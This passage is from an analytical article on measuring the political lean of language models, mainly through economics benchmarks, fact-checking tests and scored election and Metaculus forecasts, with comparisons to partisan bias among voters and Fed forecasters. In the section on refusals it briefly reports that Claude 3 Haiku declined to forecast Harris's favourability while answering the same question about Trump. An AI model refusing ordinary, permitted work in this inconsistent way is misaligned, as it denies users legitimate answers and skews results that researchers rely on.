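The gap varied by subject. It was 20.2 points in healthcare and 14.7 in welfare and redistribution, but only 1.0 in trade, which had the fewest items.

Market-truth items might simply be harder. To test this, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of every item from 1 to 5, then matched items from the two sides by subject and difficulty. With 352 items on each side, the average gap over all 20 models fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points. GPT-5 mini had the correct answers while rating, so it may have rated items as difficult because their answers differed from what it would have predicted. If GPT-5 mini leans towards intervention, this would have made market-truth items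 look harder than they are, and the matching would have removed some of the bias the study was meant to detect.

After matching, the number of models with a positive error score rose from 15 to 18. This is weaker evidence than it seems because matching discarded 155 intervention-truth items and only 19 market-truth items, which removed many more opportunities for market-leaning errors than for intervention-leaning ones. A faction would produce the same effect by dropping questions after seeing how they resolved.

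Lee and colleagues also fitted a regression to the full set, controlling for model, subject, difficulty and the sign of the published effect. The odds of a correct answer were about 50% higher on intervention-truth items. This difference is statistically significant, but the calculation treats findings from the same paper as independent, which probably overstates the precision of the estimate.

Changing the prompt made little difference to the gap. Across five alternative wordings tested on sixteen of the models, the average gap stayed between 7.4 and 9.6 points for closed models and between 13.1 and 14.6 for open ones. Results from political questionnaires have often been far less stable when the wording changed.

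### Before and after instruction tuning

Lee and colleagues also compared the base versions of two Qwen models with the instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further as assistants. In Qwen 3 14B, the gap was already 11.5 points in the base version and rose to 16.4 after tuning. In Qwen 3 8B, it rose from 9.9 to 20.3. The base models' error scores were close to zero (−2.0 and +1.9) and rose to +9.6 and +16.9 after tuning.

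These results suggest that the unequal accuracy begins in pretraining and that the directional errors appear mostly after tuning. However, the base models got fewer than half of the contested items right, and a model that often guesses may have a lean that doesn't show in its errors.

*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* suggests a larger role for pretraining. It measured the probability ten models assigned to texts from different parties, in datasets covering 37 languages. The models assigned lower probability to texts from far-right and nationalist parties than to those from social democrats, and results for base and tuned versions were highly correlated. The two studies needn't conflict, because a model can assign low probability to a party's language without predicting that its policies will fail. Later training could plausibly add a lean too, since Fulay and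 colleagues found that all the ready-made reward models they tested scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones.

### The published record as a yardstick

A published finding is a much better standard than a quiz designer's idea of the political centre, but it isn't the same as the truth. Journals may be more likely to publish some results than others, and economists choose which policies to study. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that both could skew the benchmark.

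If journals published too many results that favour intervention, a model that predicted the true effects would underpredict those results and look biased towards markets, while a model that had absorbed the journals' skew would get a tilt of zero. Such publication bias would therefore hide a left-wing lean, though it could also help explain the accuracy gap.

Some evidence links economists' politics to their results. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024), in *Political Language in Economics*, estimated economists' partisanship from the phrases in their articles. Columbia Business School quotes Kogut as saying that, on taxation, results differ by as much as 17% between the most left-wing and the most right-wing researcher. This is a correlation, and economists' findings could influence their politics.

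It remains unclear how much researchers' politics affect what they publish. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reported on an experiment that seemed to provide stronger evidence of an effect. In it, 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to estimate whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. According to the working-paper version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, teams that favoured immigration found more positive effects and teams that opposed it found more negative ones. But Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the association depended on a coding error, which had effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams that contradicted it.

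### Memory, coders and the meaning of "left"

The papers may have been in the models' training data. In the earlier *EconCausal* study, Lee and colleagues gave models 68 findings without naming the source. Closed models identified the title, an author and the journal 22.7% of the time, and open models did so 0.6% of the time. Models that could identify a paper were not reliably better at predicting its result, but a model can learn a result in training without being able to identify its source.

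The researchers also tested the models on 101 questions about papers released after August 2025. Closed models were 4.7 points less accurate than on the main set, and open models were 1.0 point more accurate. The task was different, though, because the models also saw the result of a related study, and the researchers didn't report results separately for intervention-truth and market-truth items. Nobody seems to have measured the ideological gap on findings that the models could not have seen. Still, explicit recall is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, because the open models had the larger gap and could hardly ever name a paper.

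Using models as coders is a more serious problem, because the four coding models come from families that Lee and colleagues also tested. If the coders tend to assign the result they expect to the interventionist side, a similar model taking the test will appear to favour intervention. Titles that reveal the finding, as some do, make this worse. The professors' approval is reassuring, but a better check would be to have economists from both camps write down what they expect without seeing the models' answers.

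Economic intervention is also only one part of the difference between left and right. The test has no questions about elections or wars, and it covers crime or immigration only where economists have studied them. It could therefore miss a model that is neutral on the minimum wage but badly biased about elections. Even within economics, support for intervention is not always left-wing. Tariffs are a government intervention, but their most prominent supporter in the United States has been a Republican president.

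### Other facts that suit one side

Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026) describes a more direct test by Just Facts, a research organisation. Just Facts wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, each designed to elicit a falsehood popular on one side of politics. One question asks what share of American households with children have a child who goes hungry on an average day because of poverty. The correct answer is less than 1%, and the question targets a falsehood popular on the left. Another asks whether the US spends more per school pupil than any other country. It doesn't, although Donald Trump has said it does.

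| Chatbot | Correct when the trap is a right-wing falsehood | Correct when the trap is a left-wing falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% | 75% |
| Gemini | 91% | 76% |
| Claude | 91% | 81% |
| Grok | 73% | 84% |

Three of the four chatbots were more accurate when the facts were unfavorable to the right, the same direction as in the economics test. Only ChatGPT's difference was statistically significant. The percentages and the total of 74 wrong answers are consistent with 33 right-wing traps and 67 left-wing ones. Grok, the exception, had a higher error rate on the right-wing traps, but if that is the split, it gave fewer wrong answers on them (9) than on the left-wing ones (11).

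Just Facts fixed its analysis plan in advance and used new accounts, but it chose the questions itself, and nothing ensures that the two sides' traps are equally difficult. Some answers also depend on definitions. For example, government funding per college student has risen since 2000 if federal money is included, but the politicians Just Facts accuses of a falsehood counted only state and local spending.

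The direction of the errors varies. The GPT model that readily rejected falsehoods about the AfD in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* showed no false beliefs about the AfD or the centre-right CDU/CSU, but some about left-leaning parties. A model can be biased against a party and still answer factual questions about it accurately, perhaps because the news covers that party heavily.

Another approach is to measure the political lean of claims that models make up. In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had four small or older models answer questions about 21,727 American news articles, using only the article in question. A classifier labelled each sentence that the article didn't support as left-leaning or right-leaning. It labelled 67.5% of these sentences as left-leaning, and 63.2% even when the article came from a right-wing source.

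The researchers compared these shares with 50%, which is the right baseline only if the classifier would split politically neutral sentences evenly between left and right. It was trained on whole articles and was only moderately accurate on them, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.74 out of 1. The published figures also imply that it labeled about 70% of the sentences invented from left-wing articles as left-leaning, barely more than the share for right-wing articles. This could be because the models lean left when they invent sentences, or because the classifier leans left when a sentence contains few political cues.

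Some audits measure accuracy and political lean separately. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions, and The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. When answers were biased, those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. These figures don't show whether the factual errors favoured either side.

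An unbiased model might not find fault with both sides equally often. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) analysed 1,671,841 fact-checking requests that users of X sent to Grok and Perplexity. Both bots were more likely to rate posts as inaccurate when they came from Republican-leaning accounts, and earlier studies had found the same pattern among professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary people. Republicans' posts in this sample may have been less accurate. To test for bias, researchers need to know which claims are true as well as how many a model rejects from each side.

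### Predicting results before publication

Asking models to forecast future events would fix several of these problems. The outcomes can't be in a model's training data, journals don't select them, and the questions can cover elections and wars as well as economics. Forecasts are also probabilities, so the scores can reflect a model's confidence. The economics test gives the same mark to a model that assigns a 51% probability to a minimum wage having cost jobs as to one that assigns 99%.

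The main drawback of using forecasts instead of published findings would be that forecasts test beliefs about causes only indirectly. A model with a biased view of the minimum wage might still forecast employment well. Researchers would also have to wait for the answers, whereas the journals supplied 878 answers at once.

A compromise is to have models predict the results of finished but unpublished studies. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method (2025)* describes a 2024 test by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the results of preregistered survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.85, and about as strongly in a set of unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data. Nobody appears to have sorted such predictions by which political side the result favoured.

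Researchers could do this for contested policies by asking a model for the probability of each result, then calculating the tilt when the studies appear. However, GPT-4's predictions correlated only weakly with the results of field experiments, which measure what people do outside a survey and are often more relevant to policy arguments.

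## Forecasts that language models have already made

Language models have already forecast two American elections whose results are now known. Researchers collected these forecasts mostly to find out whether a model could replace a pollster, and few of the forecasts give the probability of an event. Their errors still have a direction. The largest errors in 2024 favoured the Democrats, while those in 2026 went both ways. Larger archives of forecasts on all kinds of subjects show how easily something other than politics can produce or hide a tilt.

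### Harris and Trump in 2024

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) uses a dataset of questions that researchers had put to about a dozen models almost every day of the 2024 presidential campaign. One question asked the model to predict what percentage of voters in an exit poll (a survey of people who have just voted) would have a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris and what percentage an unfavourable one. Another asked the same about Donald Trump. On September 23, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put Harris at 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable, with the other 7% giving no answer.

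Parikh and colleagues compared the predictions with five polls from the campaign, by Ipsos, ABC News with Ipsos, Quinnipiac, Gallup and CNN. Nine model configurations gave usable answers about Harris, and all nine predicted higher favourability for her than the polls showed, on average over the campaign. The median prediction was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o predicted well above 80%. Giving a model internet access didn't reliably bring its predictions closer to the polls.

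The errors on Trump were smaller, and their direction depended on the poll. The models put his favourability 5 to 8 points lower than Quinnipiac and Gallup did, but higher than the other three polls, including ABC's. Quinnipiac and ABC polled on the same five days in August, but Quinnipiac interviewed likely voters and ABC interviewed adults in general. Since the prompt asked about voters, Quinnipiac is probably the fairer comparison, and by that standard the errors on both candidates favoured the Democrats.

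The paper gives three cautions about calling this a left-wing bias. First, the predictions are estimates of public opinion, not preferences between candidates, and they may just repeat a skew in the training data. Second, the error on Harris was much larger than the error on Trump, which suggests that the models had less information about her. Trump had been in the news for a decade, whereas Harris had been a presidential candidate for only a few months. Third, the size of each error depends on the choice of poll.

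The first caution would matter a lot in an opinion audit but matters less here, because a tilt is a pattern of errors and doesn't require the forecaster to prefer anyone. The second explains why the errors on Harris were large, but not why all nine were in the same direction. That agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from nine separate models, since some of the configurations were the same model with and without internet access. The third doesn't change the result for Harris, because the models overestimated her when measured against every poll.

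These are predictions of survey percentages. *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction*, dated November 4, 2024, the day before the vote, gave a probability for the election itself. The method was to ask a model what share of the vote each candidate would win in each state, and to record the probability it assigned to each whole number from 0 to 100. Combining the states gave Harris a 95% chance of winning, with an expected result of 303 electoral votes to 235. Trump won by 312 to 226, so the signed error on whether Harris would win was 0.95 − 0 = +0.95.

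The 95% is too high because the calculation treats the states as independent, when a candidate who does unexpectedly well in one state usually does so in others. The model may also have simply predicted a repeat of the last election, since the expected result matches the 303 to 235 Democratic win that would have occurred if every state had voted in 2024 for the same party as in 2020. That probably doesn't fully explain the forecast, however, because the same method favoured Democrats in most of the hypothetical contests that the researchers tried between other politicians. Those forecasts can't be scored because the contests never took place.

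### Simulated voters

Another way to forecast an election is to have a model imitate individual voters and then count the votes. In *Matching-LLM*, Jiang, Wei and Zhang (2024) gave GPT-4o the demographic profiles of 6,571 people from a 2020 election survey and asked how each would choose between Trump and Harris. Their simulation, finished before the 2024 election, predicted 319 electoral votes for the Republicans, who won 312.

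That looks like an excellent forecast with a slight Republican lean, but the simulation got eight states wrong.

| | States given to the wrong party | Electoral votes misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Errors favouring the Democrats | Georgia, Mississippi, Nevada | 28 |
| Errors favouring the Republicans | Maine, Minnesota, New Hampshire, Rhode Island, Virginia | 35, including one from Nebraska |

The simulation ignored that Maine and Nebraska can split their electoral votes. The errors almost cancelled out, leaving a difference of 7 electoral votes (35 − 28). Mississippi and Rhode Island weren't close in the actual election, so some of these mistakes probably come from having few profiles in small states. Three errors in one direction and five in the other are no evidence of a tilt. Simply averaging each party's vote in the two previous elections got only two states wrong, although its national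 total of 291 electoral votes was further off.

Both GPT-4o results concern Harris and Trump in 2024. Asking directly about Harris's favourability gave a very large error in her favour, while simulating voters gave almost none. The two tasks measure different things, since people can vote for a candidate they dislike. Even so, a model's lean on one kind of election question evidently need not carry over to another.

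Simulated answers can also be less accurate for one party's supporters. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict how 340 Americans had answered two questions about vaccines in a 2022 survey. On a five-point question about whether vaccines are safe, the models' predictions were off by about 0.6 points on average for Democrats. For Republicans, the average error was 0.86 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 1.23 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The differences between groups were smaller on the question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety.

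Like a Brier score, the average size of a model's misses doesn't show their direction. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that every respondent would agree that vaccines are safe. Claude predicted that 34% would disagree, when only 4% did. Both models were less accurate about Republicans, but GPT-5.4-mini overestimated the public's trust in vaccines and Claude underestimated it. Neither error obviously favours the left, and both concern answers that people had already given, not future events.

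### The 2026 midterms

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Morris (2026) estimated from early counts that they would hold 255 to 260 House seats (*FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*). On the eve of the election, the prediction market Polymarket gave them a 94.5% chance of winning the House and a 76% chance of winning the Senate.

The best test of a language model on these elections is Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* Verasight, a polling company, had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimate how 1,000 invented voters in each of 14 states would vote for the Senate. It finalized the forecasts five weeks before the election, so the model couldn't have known the results. On average, the forecasts overstated the Republicans' margin by 5.7 points, and they correctly predicted 9 of the 14 winners.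 Polling averages from the same day overstated the margin by 3.8 points and correctly predicted 10 winners.

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in simulated surveys doing badly, and it used preliminary returns. But the result is hard to reconcile with a general left-wing lean in models' forecasts. It isn't strong evidence of a right-wing lean either. Most of the error also appears in the polls, which suggests that the Democrats did better in the last five weeks than the data showed, or that everyone underestimated them. Only about 1.9 points of the error are specific to the simulation. The 14 races also took place on the same day under the same national conditions, so they are far from being 14 independent tests.

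Other forecasts of the midterms are harder to score.

| Forecast | Method | Prediction | Compared with | Error favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 14 Senate races | Simulated voters | Average margin 5.7 points too Republican | Preliminary results | Republicans |
| Jiang and colleagues, Senate control | Simulated voters | Republican majority in all four versions | Result | Republicans |
| Ten chatbots, Senate control, no polls or markets | Direct question | Six of ten said Republican | Result | Republicans |
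| Ten chatbots, control of both chambers, with polls and markets | Direct question | All ten said Democratic | Result | Neither |
| Simulated House electorate | Simulated voters | Democrats ahead by 18.7 points | Polling average of 8.7 points | Democrats |

A later version of the paper by Jiang and colleagues simulated the Senate elections with DeepSeek and GPT6-luna, each alone and in combination with past results. Every forecast gave the Republicans a majority of 51 or 52 seats. But the researchers had simply assigned the special elections in Florida and Ohio to the Republicans. If those two seats had gone to the Democrats, the forecast from DeepSeek alone would have been a Democratic majority of 51.

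In the political newsletter piece *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) first told ten chatbots to read the polls and the betting markets, and all ten predicted that the Democrats would win both chambers. Without that material, six predicted that the Republicans would keep the Senate. Wheeler asked for a single answer rather than a probability, so a Senate forecast made with 50% confidence looks the same as one made with certainty.

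The exception is the House simulation in *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026), which used personas with invented life stories, memories of major events and news to read. Jonaitis and colleagues compared it with the polls, not the final vote, and they describe leftward bias as a persistent problem. If the House polls underestimated the Democrats by as much as Verasight's Senate polls did, the true margin would be about 12.5 points, and the simulation would still be six points too Democratic. Compared with a version that used only demographics, adding life stories and news moved the simulation in the right direction, towards the Democrats, but much too far.

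Simulated respondents also leaned against the Republicans in an earlier Verasight test, quoted by FlowingData, in which even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump.

Several of these results have a simple explanation that doesn't involve political preferences. A model that predicts a repeat of the most recent election in its training data will give forecasts that are too Democratic in 2024, after Joe Biden's victory, and too Republican in 2026, after Trump's. This would account for the 303–235 forecast and for the chatbots that predicted Republicans would keep the Senate when they had no current information. It might also have affected Verasight's forecasts, because the company matched its invented voters to the 2024 result. It can't account for the House simulation or for GPT-4o's optimistic forecasts for Harris. To separate the effects of outdated information from those of political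 preferences, researchers would need forecasts of several elections, some after Democratic wins and some after Republican ones.

### Three models and 568 questions

Archives of general forecasts contain far more questions than two elections provide. Spiro found a yes-bias in three models on 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models saw only each question's title and background.

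| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Metaculus community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average signed error (p − y) | +0.118 | +0.071 | +0.140 | Not reported |
| Brier score, all 568 questions | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.182 | 0.084 |
| Brier score, 414 questions without suspected leakage | 0.242 | 0.212 | 0.248 | 0.100 |

Here a positive error means the model overestimated the chance of "yes", whichever party that helps. Spiro didn't code the questions as left or right, so the study doesn't measure political tilt.

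Spiro calculates from the average error correlation of 0.77 that consulting all three models is about as useful as consulting 1.3 independent ones. But part of that correlation comes from how the errors are calculated, by subtracting the same outcome from each model's forecast.

The effect is large. Suppose two people ignore the questions and write down random probabilities, a and b, on events that each have a 50% chance of happening. Their errors are a − y and b − y. The forecasts are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, so the only thing the errors share is y, and their correlation is

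Var(y) / √[(Var(a) + Var(y)) × (Var(b) + Var(y))]

where Var means variance, a measure of spread. A yes-or-no outcome with a 50% chance has a variance of 0.25, and a number picked evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of about 0.083. The correlation is 0.25 / (0.083 + 0.25) = 0.75.

So two people guessing at random would get almost the same error correlation as Spiro's models. The models weren't guessing at random, since a random guesser would have a Brier score of 0.33. They may well share many beliefs, because they learned from much of the same text, but an error correlation of 0.77 can't show that they do. Spiro contrasts this figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. That comparison is fair only if the human figures also come from yes-or-no questions like these, because the same arithmetic applies to people.

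Political tests have the same problem. If three models answer the same questions and each has a tilt of +0.05, the results aren't three independent pieces of evidence for a left-wing bias, because a run of surprising Republican victories would raise every model's tilt at once.

Spiro also found some evidence that the errors come from people. On questions that had resolved before ChatGPT's release, the models overestimated the chance of "yes" most in the same subjects as the Metaculus community did, with a correlation of 0.87. That correlation was calculated from only five subjects, and on later questions it was −0.28. If the earlier pattern is real, a model could pick up political errors from people's writing in the same way.

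### Errors that look political

The false tilt that yes-bias creates is easy to calculate. If the bias is the same on every question,

false tilt = yes-bias × (share of questions where "yes" favours the left − share where it favours the right)

GPT-4o's yes-bias was +0.118. On a set of questions where "yes" favours the left 70% of the time, it would get a tilt of 0.118 × (0.70 − 0.30) = +0.047 without any political bias. Asking each question in both directions would cancel most of this effect. Subtracting a model's overall yes-bias wouldn't work nearly as well, because yes-bias varies by subject. In Spiro's data, the three models combined overestimated "yes" by 0.249 on technology but by only 0.074 on geopolitics.

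Confusion about dates can have a much bigger effect on a single question. Free Systems' *Can AI Reason About Politics?* describes a trading agent that Andrew Hall, the Stanford political economist, built over the 2025 holidays. The agent collected contracts from the prediction market Kalshi, searched for news, and had Anthropic's models estimate the probabilities. Its top recommendation was to bet on the Republicans winning both the House and the Senate in 2026. It put the probability at 52.9%, against a market price of 20%, because it treated the election as one the Republicans had already won. It may have found news about 2024, when they did win both.

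The Democrats' victory has since settled that question. After side coding, the agent had given the left-favoured outcome a probability of 0.471, so its signed error was 0.471 − 1 = −0.529. The error at the market price was −0.20. A tilt test would record the agent's forecast as a large error in favour of the right, although the cause was a mistake about the calendar. (The probability made no sense even on the agent's own account, since an election that the Republicans had already won should have been at 100%.)

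Hall's agent made a similar error when it gave the Labour Party a 4.1% chance of winning the next British election, while the market gave it about 25%. The agent apparently took current polls at face value and didn't consider the British voting system. The question is still open, but if Labour wins, the forecast will count as another big error in favour of the right. The agent also sometimes gave two opposing candidates probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Telling it the current date fixed most of its confusion about time. Anyone who measures tilt should also give the model the date, and should read its reasoning on the questions that contribute most to the result.

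Refusals can also produce a tilt by changing which questions are scored. In the 2024 election data, Parikh and colleagues had to leave out Claude 3 Haiku's predictions about Harris because the model refused to make them. Its stated reason was to avoid partisan predictions, but it answered the same question about Trump. GPT-4 and the offline version of Gemini 1.0 Pro gave no usable answers about either candidate.

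A model that overrates the Democrat by 0.10 in half of a set of races and the Republican by 0.10 in the other half has an expected tilt of zero. If it refuses to forecast the second half, its expected tilt is +0.10. The refusals might reflect how the developer trained the model, but they aren't forecasting errors. Researchers should therefore report the refusal rate for each side and calculate the tilt only on questions that every model being compared answered.

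Filling the gaps with a neutral number can still create a false tilt. The benchmark ForecastBench enters 0.5 for a missing forecast. In a safe Republican seat where the Democrat has a 5% chance, that creates an expected error of +0.45. ForecastBench limits the effect by requiring models to answer at least 95% of the questions. If a model skipped the remaining 5% and every missing forecast were for a seat like this, the false tilt would be 0.05 × 0.45, or about +0.02.

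### Leakage and borrowed prices

Other problems make a biased model look neutral. The most obvious is leakage, which occurs when the outcome is in the model's training data, so the model can recall it instead of forecasting it. The model in the 2024 election forecast gave Harris a 95% chance, but when the researchers asked it to "predict" the 2020 election, it got each candidate's vote share in the average state right to within half a percentage point, because its training data included the results. A test on 2020 alone would have found almost no error in either direction.

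The effect of leakage is less predictable when the model plays a role. GPT-4o's training data could also have included the 2020 results, but when Jiang and colleagues had it simulate that election voter by voter, its typical error on a party's share of a state's vote was about 14 points. A model can apparently learn an election's result and still not use it when imitating individual voters.

Spiro's models answered questions in 2025 about events going back to 2019, so they had probably seen many of the outcomes. Spiro flagged 154 of the 568 questions (27%) as likely leaked because all three models gave a probability above 0.95 or below 0.05 and were right. This filter is crude because it removes easy questions that the models could have answered without remembering the outcome, and keeps questions on which a model partly remembered it. It also guarantees that the models score worse on the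 remaining questions, because it only removes questions that they got right.

As Spiro points out, leakage pushes errors towards zero and doesn't create a lean of its own. In a political test, it therefore mostly hides bias. If a model has a tilt of +0.10 on questions it has to forecast and has memorized the answers to 27% of the set, its measured tilt will be 0.73 × 0.10 = +0.073. The safest remedy is to use only questions that resolve after the model forecasts them, as Verasight did.

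Forecasts of new events don't help measure a model's bias if the model copies them from somebody else. ForecastBench takes half of its questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and the standard prompt includes the market price or crowd forecast from ten days before the deadline. Dominus (2026) analysed 423,396 resolved forecasts on these questions in *The Copier Line*. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests.

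ForecastBench has run some models on the same questions with and without the price, which shows how much the models depend on it. Dominus reports the results on an index where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always answers 50% scores 50.

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
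| The price itself, unchanged | 70.9 |

Without the market price, these models barely beat someone who knows nothing, and with it they did worse than if they had just repeated it. These were simple runs without search tools, and the best systems are much stronger. But one of the top 30 entries still had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of a market price. Dominus, who writes under a pseudonym, cautions that this doesn't prove copying, since good forecasters will often agree with a good market.

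A model that copies the market takes on whatever political lean the market has and loses its own. If a forecast is 80% market price and 20% the model's own estimate, a tilt of +0.10 in that estimate shifts the forecast by only 0.2 × 0.10 = +0.02. Wheeler's ten chatbots, which agreed about the Senate only after reading the polls and markets, are an extreme case of this copying.

Whether researchers should show a model market prices depends on what they want to measure. A company that uses a forecasting system with live market data should test it with that data, because the company will act on those forecasts. To find out what a model predicts about politics on its own, researchers have to withhold market prices and check that it doesn't look them up.

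### How good the forecasts are now

Spiro's models were far less accurate than the Metaculus community, but the best current systems are close to expert forecasters in accuracy. In Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of only 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Metaculus put the uncertainty on the spring result at about 3.6 points either way. Individual experts still have an edge, since humans took the top four places in the summer ranking. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition, the Metaculus Cup, in August. De Neufville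 works with a company that makes one of the agents.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, went further in July with *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which compares models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. But as Dominus explains, the superforecasters gave their forecasts once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved, whereas new models keep entering with new questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the claim in *Not So Fast*. It says that language models haven't matched superforecasters in its client work, though it admits that the sample is small. It seems fair to say that the best systems are roughly level with experts on short-term questions, and that nobody has shown them to be clearly better.

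This makes a test for tilt more worthwhile, because people are more likely to rely on forecasts that are as good as an expert's. Expert-level accuracy doesn't rule out a political bias, however. If a forecaster starts with no tilt and then adds t to every side-coded forecast, the average squared error changes by

average of (p + t − y)² − average of (p − y)² = t² + 2t × (average of p − y) = t²

since the average of p − y is zero to begin with. A tilt of 0.05 therefore costs only 0.0025 on the Brier score. For comparison, the superforecasters' whole advantage over the market price on their 57 questions was 0.0173. A model could overrate every left-favoured outcome by five percentage points and hardly lose a place in the rankings, especially as many of the questions aren't about politics.

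The large archives could reveal such a tilt, but Spiro sorts the errors by subject and Dominus sorts them by how certain the market was, and neither sorts them by political side. Hall's account of the Kalshi agent describes individual mistakes and gives no average. ForecastBench publishes its forecasts, and more than 3,000 of its market questions have resolved, so the missing step is to label the questions by political side.

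About half of those questions had a market price within 0.05 of 0 or 1, so a forecaster who had seen the price had little room for a political error. The paired runs are probably the most useful data. A researcher could side-code the political questions and calculate each model's tilt with and without the price. The tilt without the price would measure the model's own lean, although the estimate would be noisy because those forecasts barely beat 50%. The difference between the two tilts would show how much of that lean the price removes.

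## The same test applied to people, institutions and markets

Researchers have sorted voters' election predictions, the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts and betting-market prices by political side. Their studies often contain thousands of forecasts but cover only a few elections or presidents, so it is hard to tell an error caused by political bias from an ordinary surprise that happened to occur under one party.

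### Voters who expect their own side to win

Nine in ten voters in American presidential races now expect their preferred candidate to win, a sharp increase from two decades ago, according to *Partisan Wishful Thinking in Polarized Times*. In a close race, nearly half of them will be wrong.

*Wishful Thinking and Social Influence in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* collected probabilities for the results in individual states from more than 19,000 people. Every question was about whether Barack Obama or John McCain would win, so it is easy to code which side each outcome favors. Republicans gave McCain higher probabilities than other respondents did, and their predictions were less accurate overall.

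The difference in accuracy doesn't show that Republicans were more biased, because McCain's loss could by itself have made their forecasts look worse. Suppose Obama has a 60% chance of winning a state, Democrats say 70% and Republicans say 50%. Both groups are off by ten points. If Obama wins, the Democrats' Brier score is 0.09 and the Republicans' is 0.25. If McCain wins, the Democrats score 0.49 and the Republicans still score 0.25. Over many unrelated elections both groups would average 0.25, but in any single election the winner's supporters tend to look like better forecasters.

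A gap between the parties could also arise without wishful thinking. People might warm to a candidate they expect to win, or a third factor, such as living among that candidate's supporters, might affect both their hopes and their expectations. To separate these explanations, *Wishful Thinking in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* surveyed uncommitted young voters four times in the month before the election. Their preferences shaped their later expectations, not the other way around. This is good evidence for wishful thinking, although it comes from one election and one unusual group of voters.

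Biased individuals can still produce an accurate average. *Citizen Forecasts of the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* (2012) found that individual biases balanced out, and that the group's predictions beat the betting market Intrade and the poll-based forecasts of FiveThirtyEight. But whether biases balance out depends on who is in the crowd. If Democrats and Republicans each overrate their own candidate by 0.15, an evenly divided crowd has no tilt, but a crowd that is 70% Democratic has a tilt of 0.70 × 0.15 − 0.30 × 0.15 = +0.06. Adding more people in the same proportions wouldn't reduce the tilt.

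### The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts

Before each meeting of the committee that sets American interest rates, economists on the Federal Reserve's staff forecast inflation in a document nicknamed the Greenbook. Gandrud and Grafström (2015), in *Inflated Expectations*, compared these forecasts with actual inflation from 1969 to 2007. They measured each error as a share of actual inflation:

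error = (forecast − actual) / actual

A forecast of 3.3% when inflation turns out to be 3% is therefore an error of +10%. For forecasts made two quarters ahead, the average errors were:

| Period | Average error | After side coding |
|---|---|---|
| Republican presidents | −11% | −11% |
| Democratic presidents | +13% | −13% |
| All presidents | −4% | about −12% |

In the last column, high inflation counts as good for whichever party is out of power, so the sign changes under a Democrat, when high inflation favours the right. Both errors then favour the right, because the staff expected more inflation than occurred under Democrats and less than occurred under Republicans. Vindication coding gives the same result, since the errors fit a common belief that Democratic governments are more inflationary.

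The raw average of −4% shows almost none of this. Earlier researchers had found the forecasts unbiased over the whole period. One earlier study had averaged the absolute errors, which discards their direction, as a Brier score does.

After controlling for government spending, unemployment, recessions and other conditions, Gandrud and Grafström estimated errors of +18% under Democrats and −12% under Republicans. They think the staff relied on a mental shortcut about what each party does in office. If the staff had wanted Republicans to win, the errors should have grown as elections approached, when forecasts would be most useful for justifying a rise or cut in interest rates. They found no such growth, but with nine presidential elections in the data, they could easily have missed a modest increase.

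William Clark and Vincent Arel-Bundock studied a different possible bias at the Fed, in its interest rates. They found that between 1953 and 2008, as elections approached, the Fed loosened policy under Republican presidents and tightened it under Democratic ones (Clark 2012, *Independent, but Not Indifferent*). An interest rate is a decision, so later outcomes can't show that it was wrong the way they can with a forecast.

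Their finding suggests another explanation for the forecasting errors. Greenbook forecasts assume that policy won't change, so if the Fed then raises rates under a Democrat, inflation may come in below even a reasonable forecast. But Gandrud and Grafström controlled for changes in the Fed's discount rate, and the party difference remained. Interest rates also take a long time to have their full effect, so a change within two quarters probably couldn't explain errors this large.

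A more serious problem is that the main regressions use 135 quarters but only seven presidents, two of them Democrats (Jimmy Carter and Bill Clinton). Even if those two had the highest average errors, that would happen by chance one time in 21.

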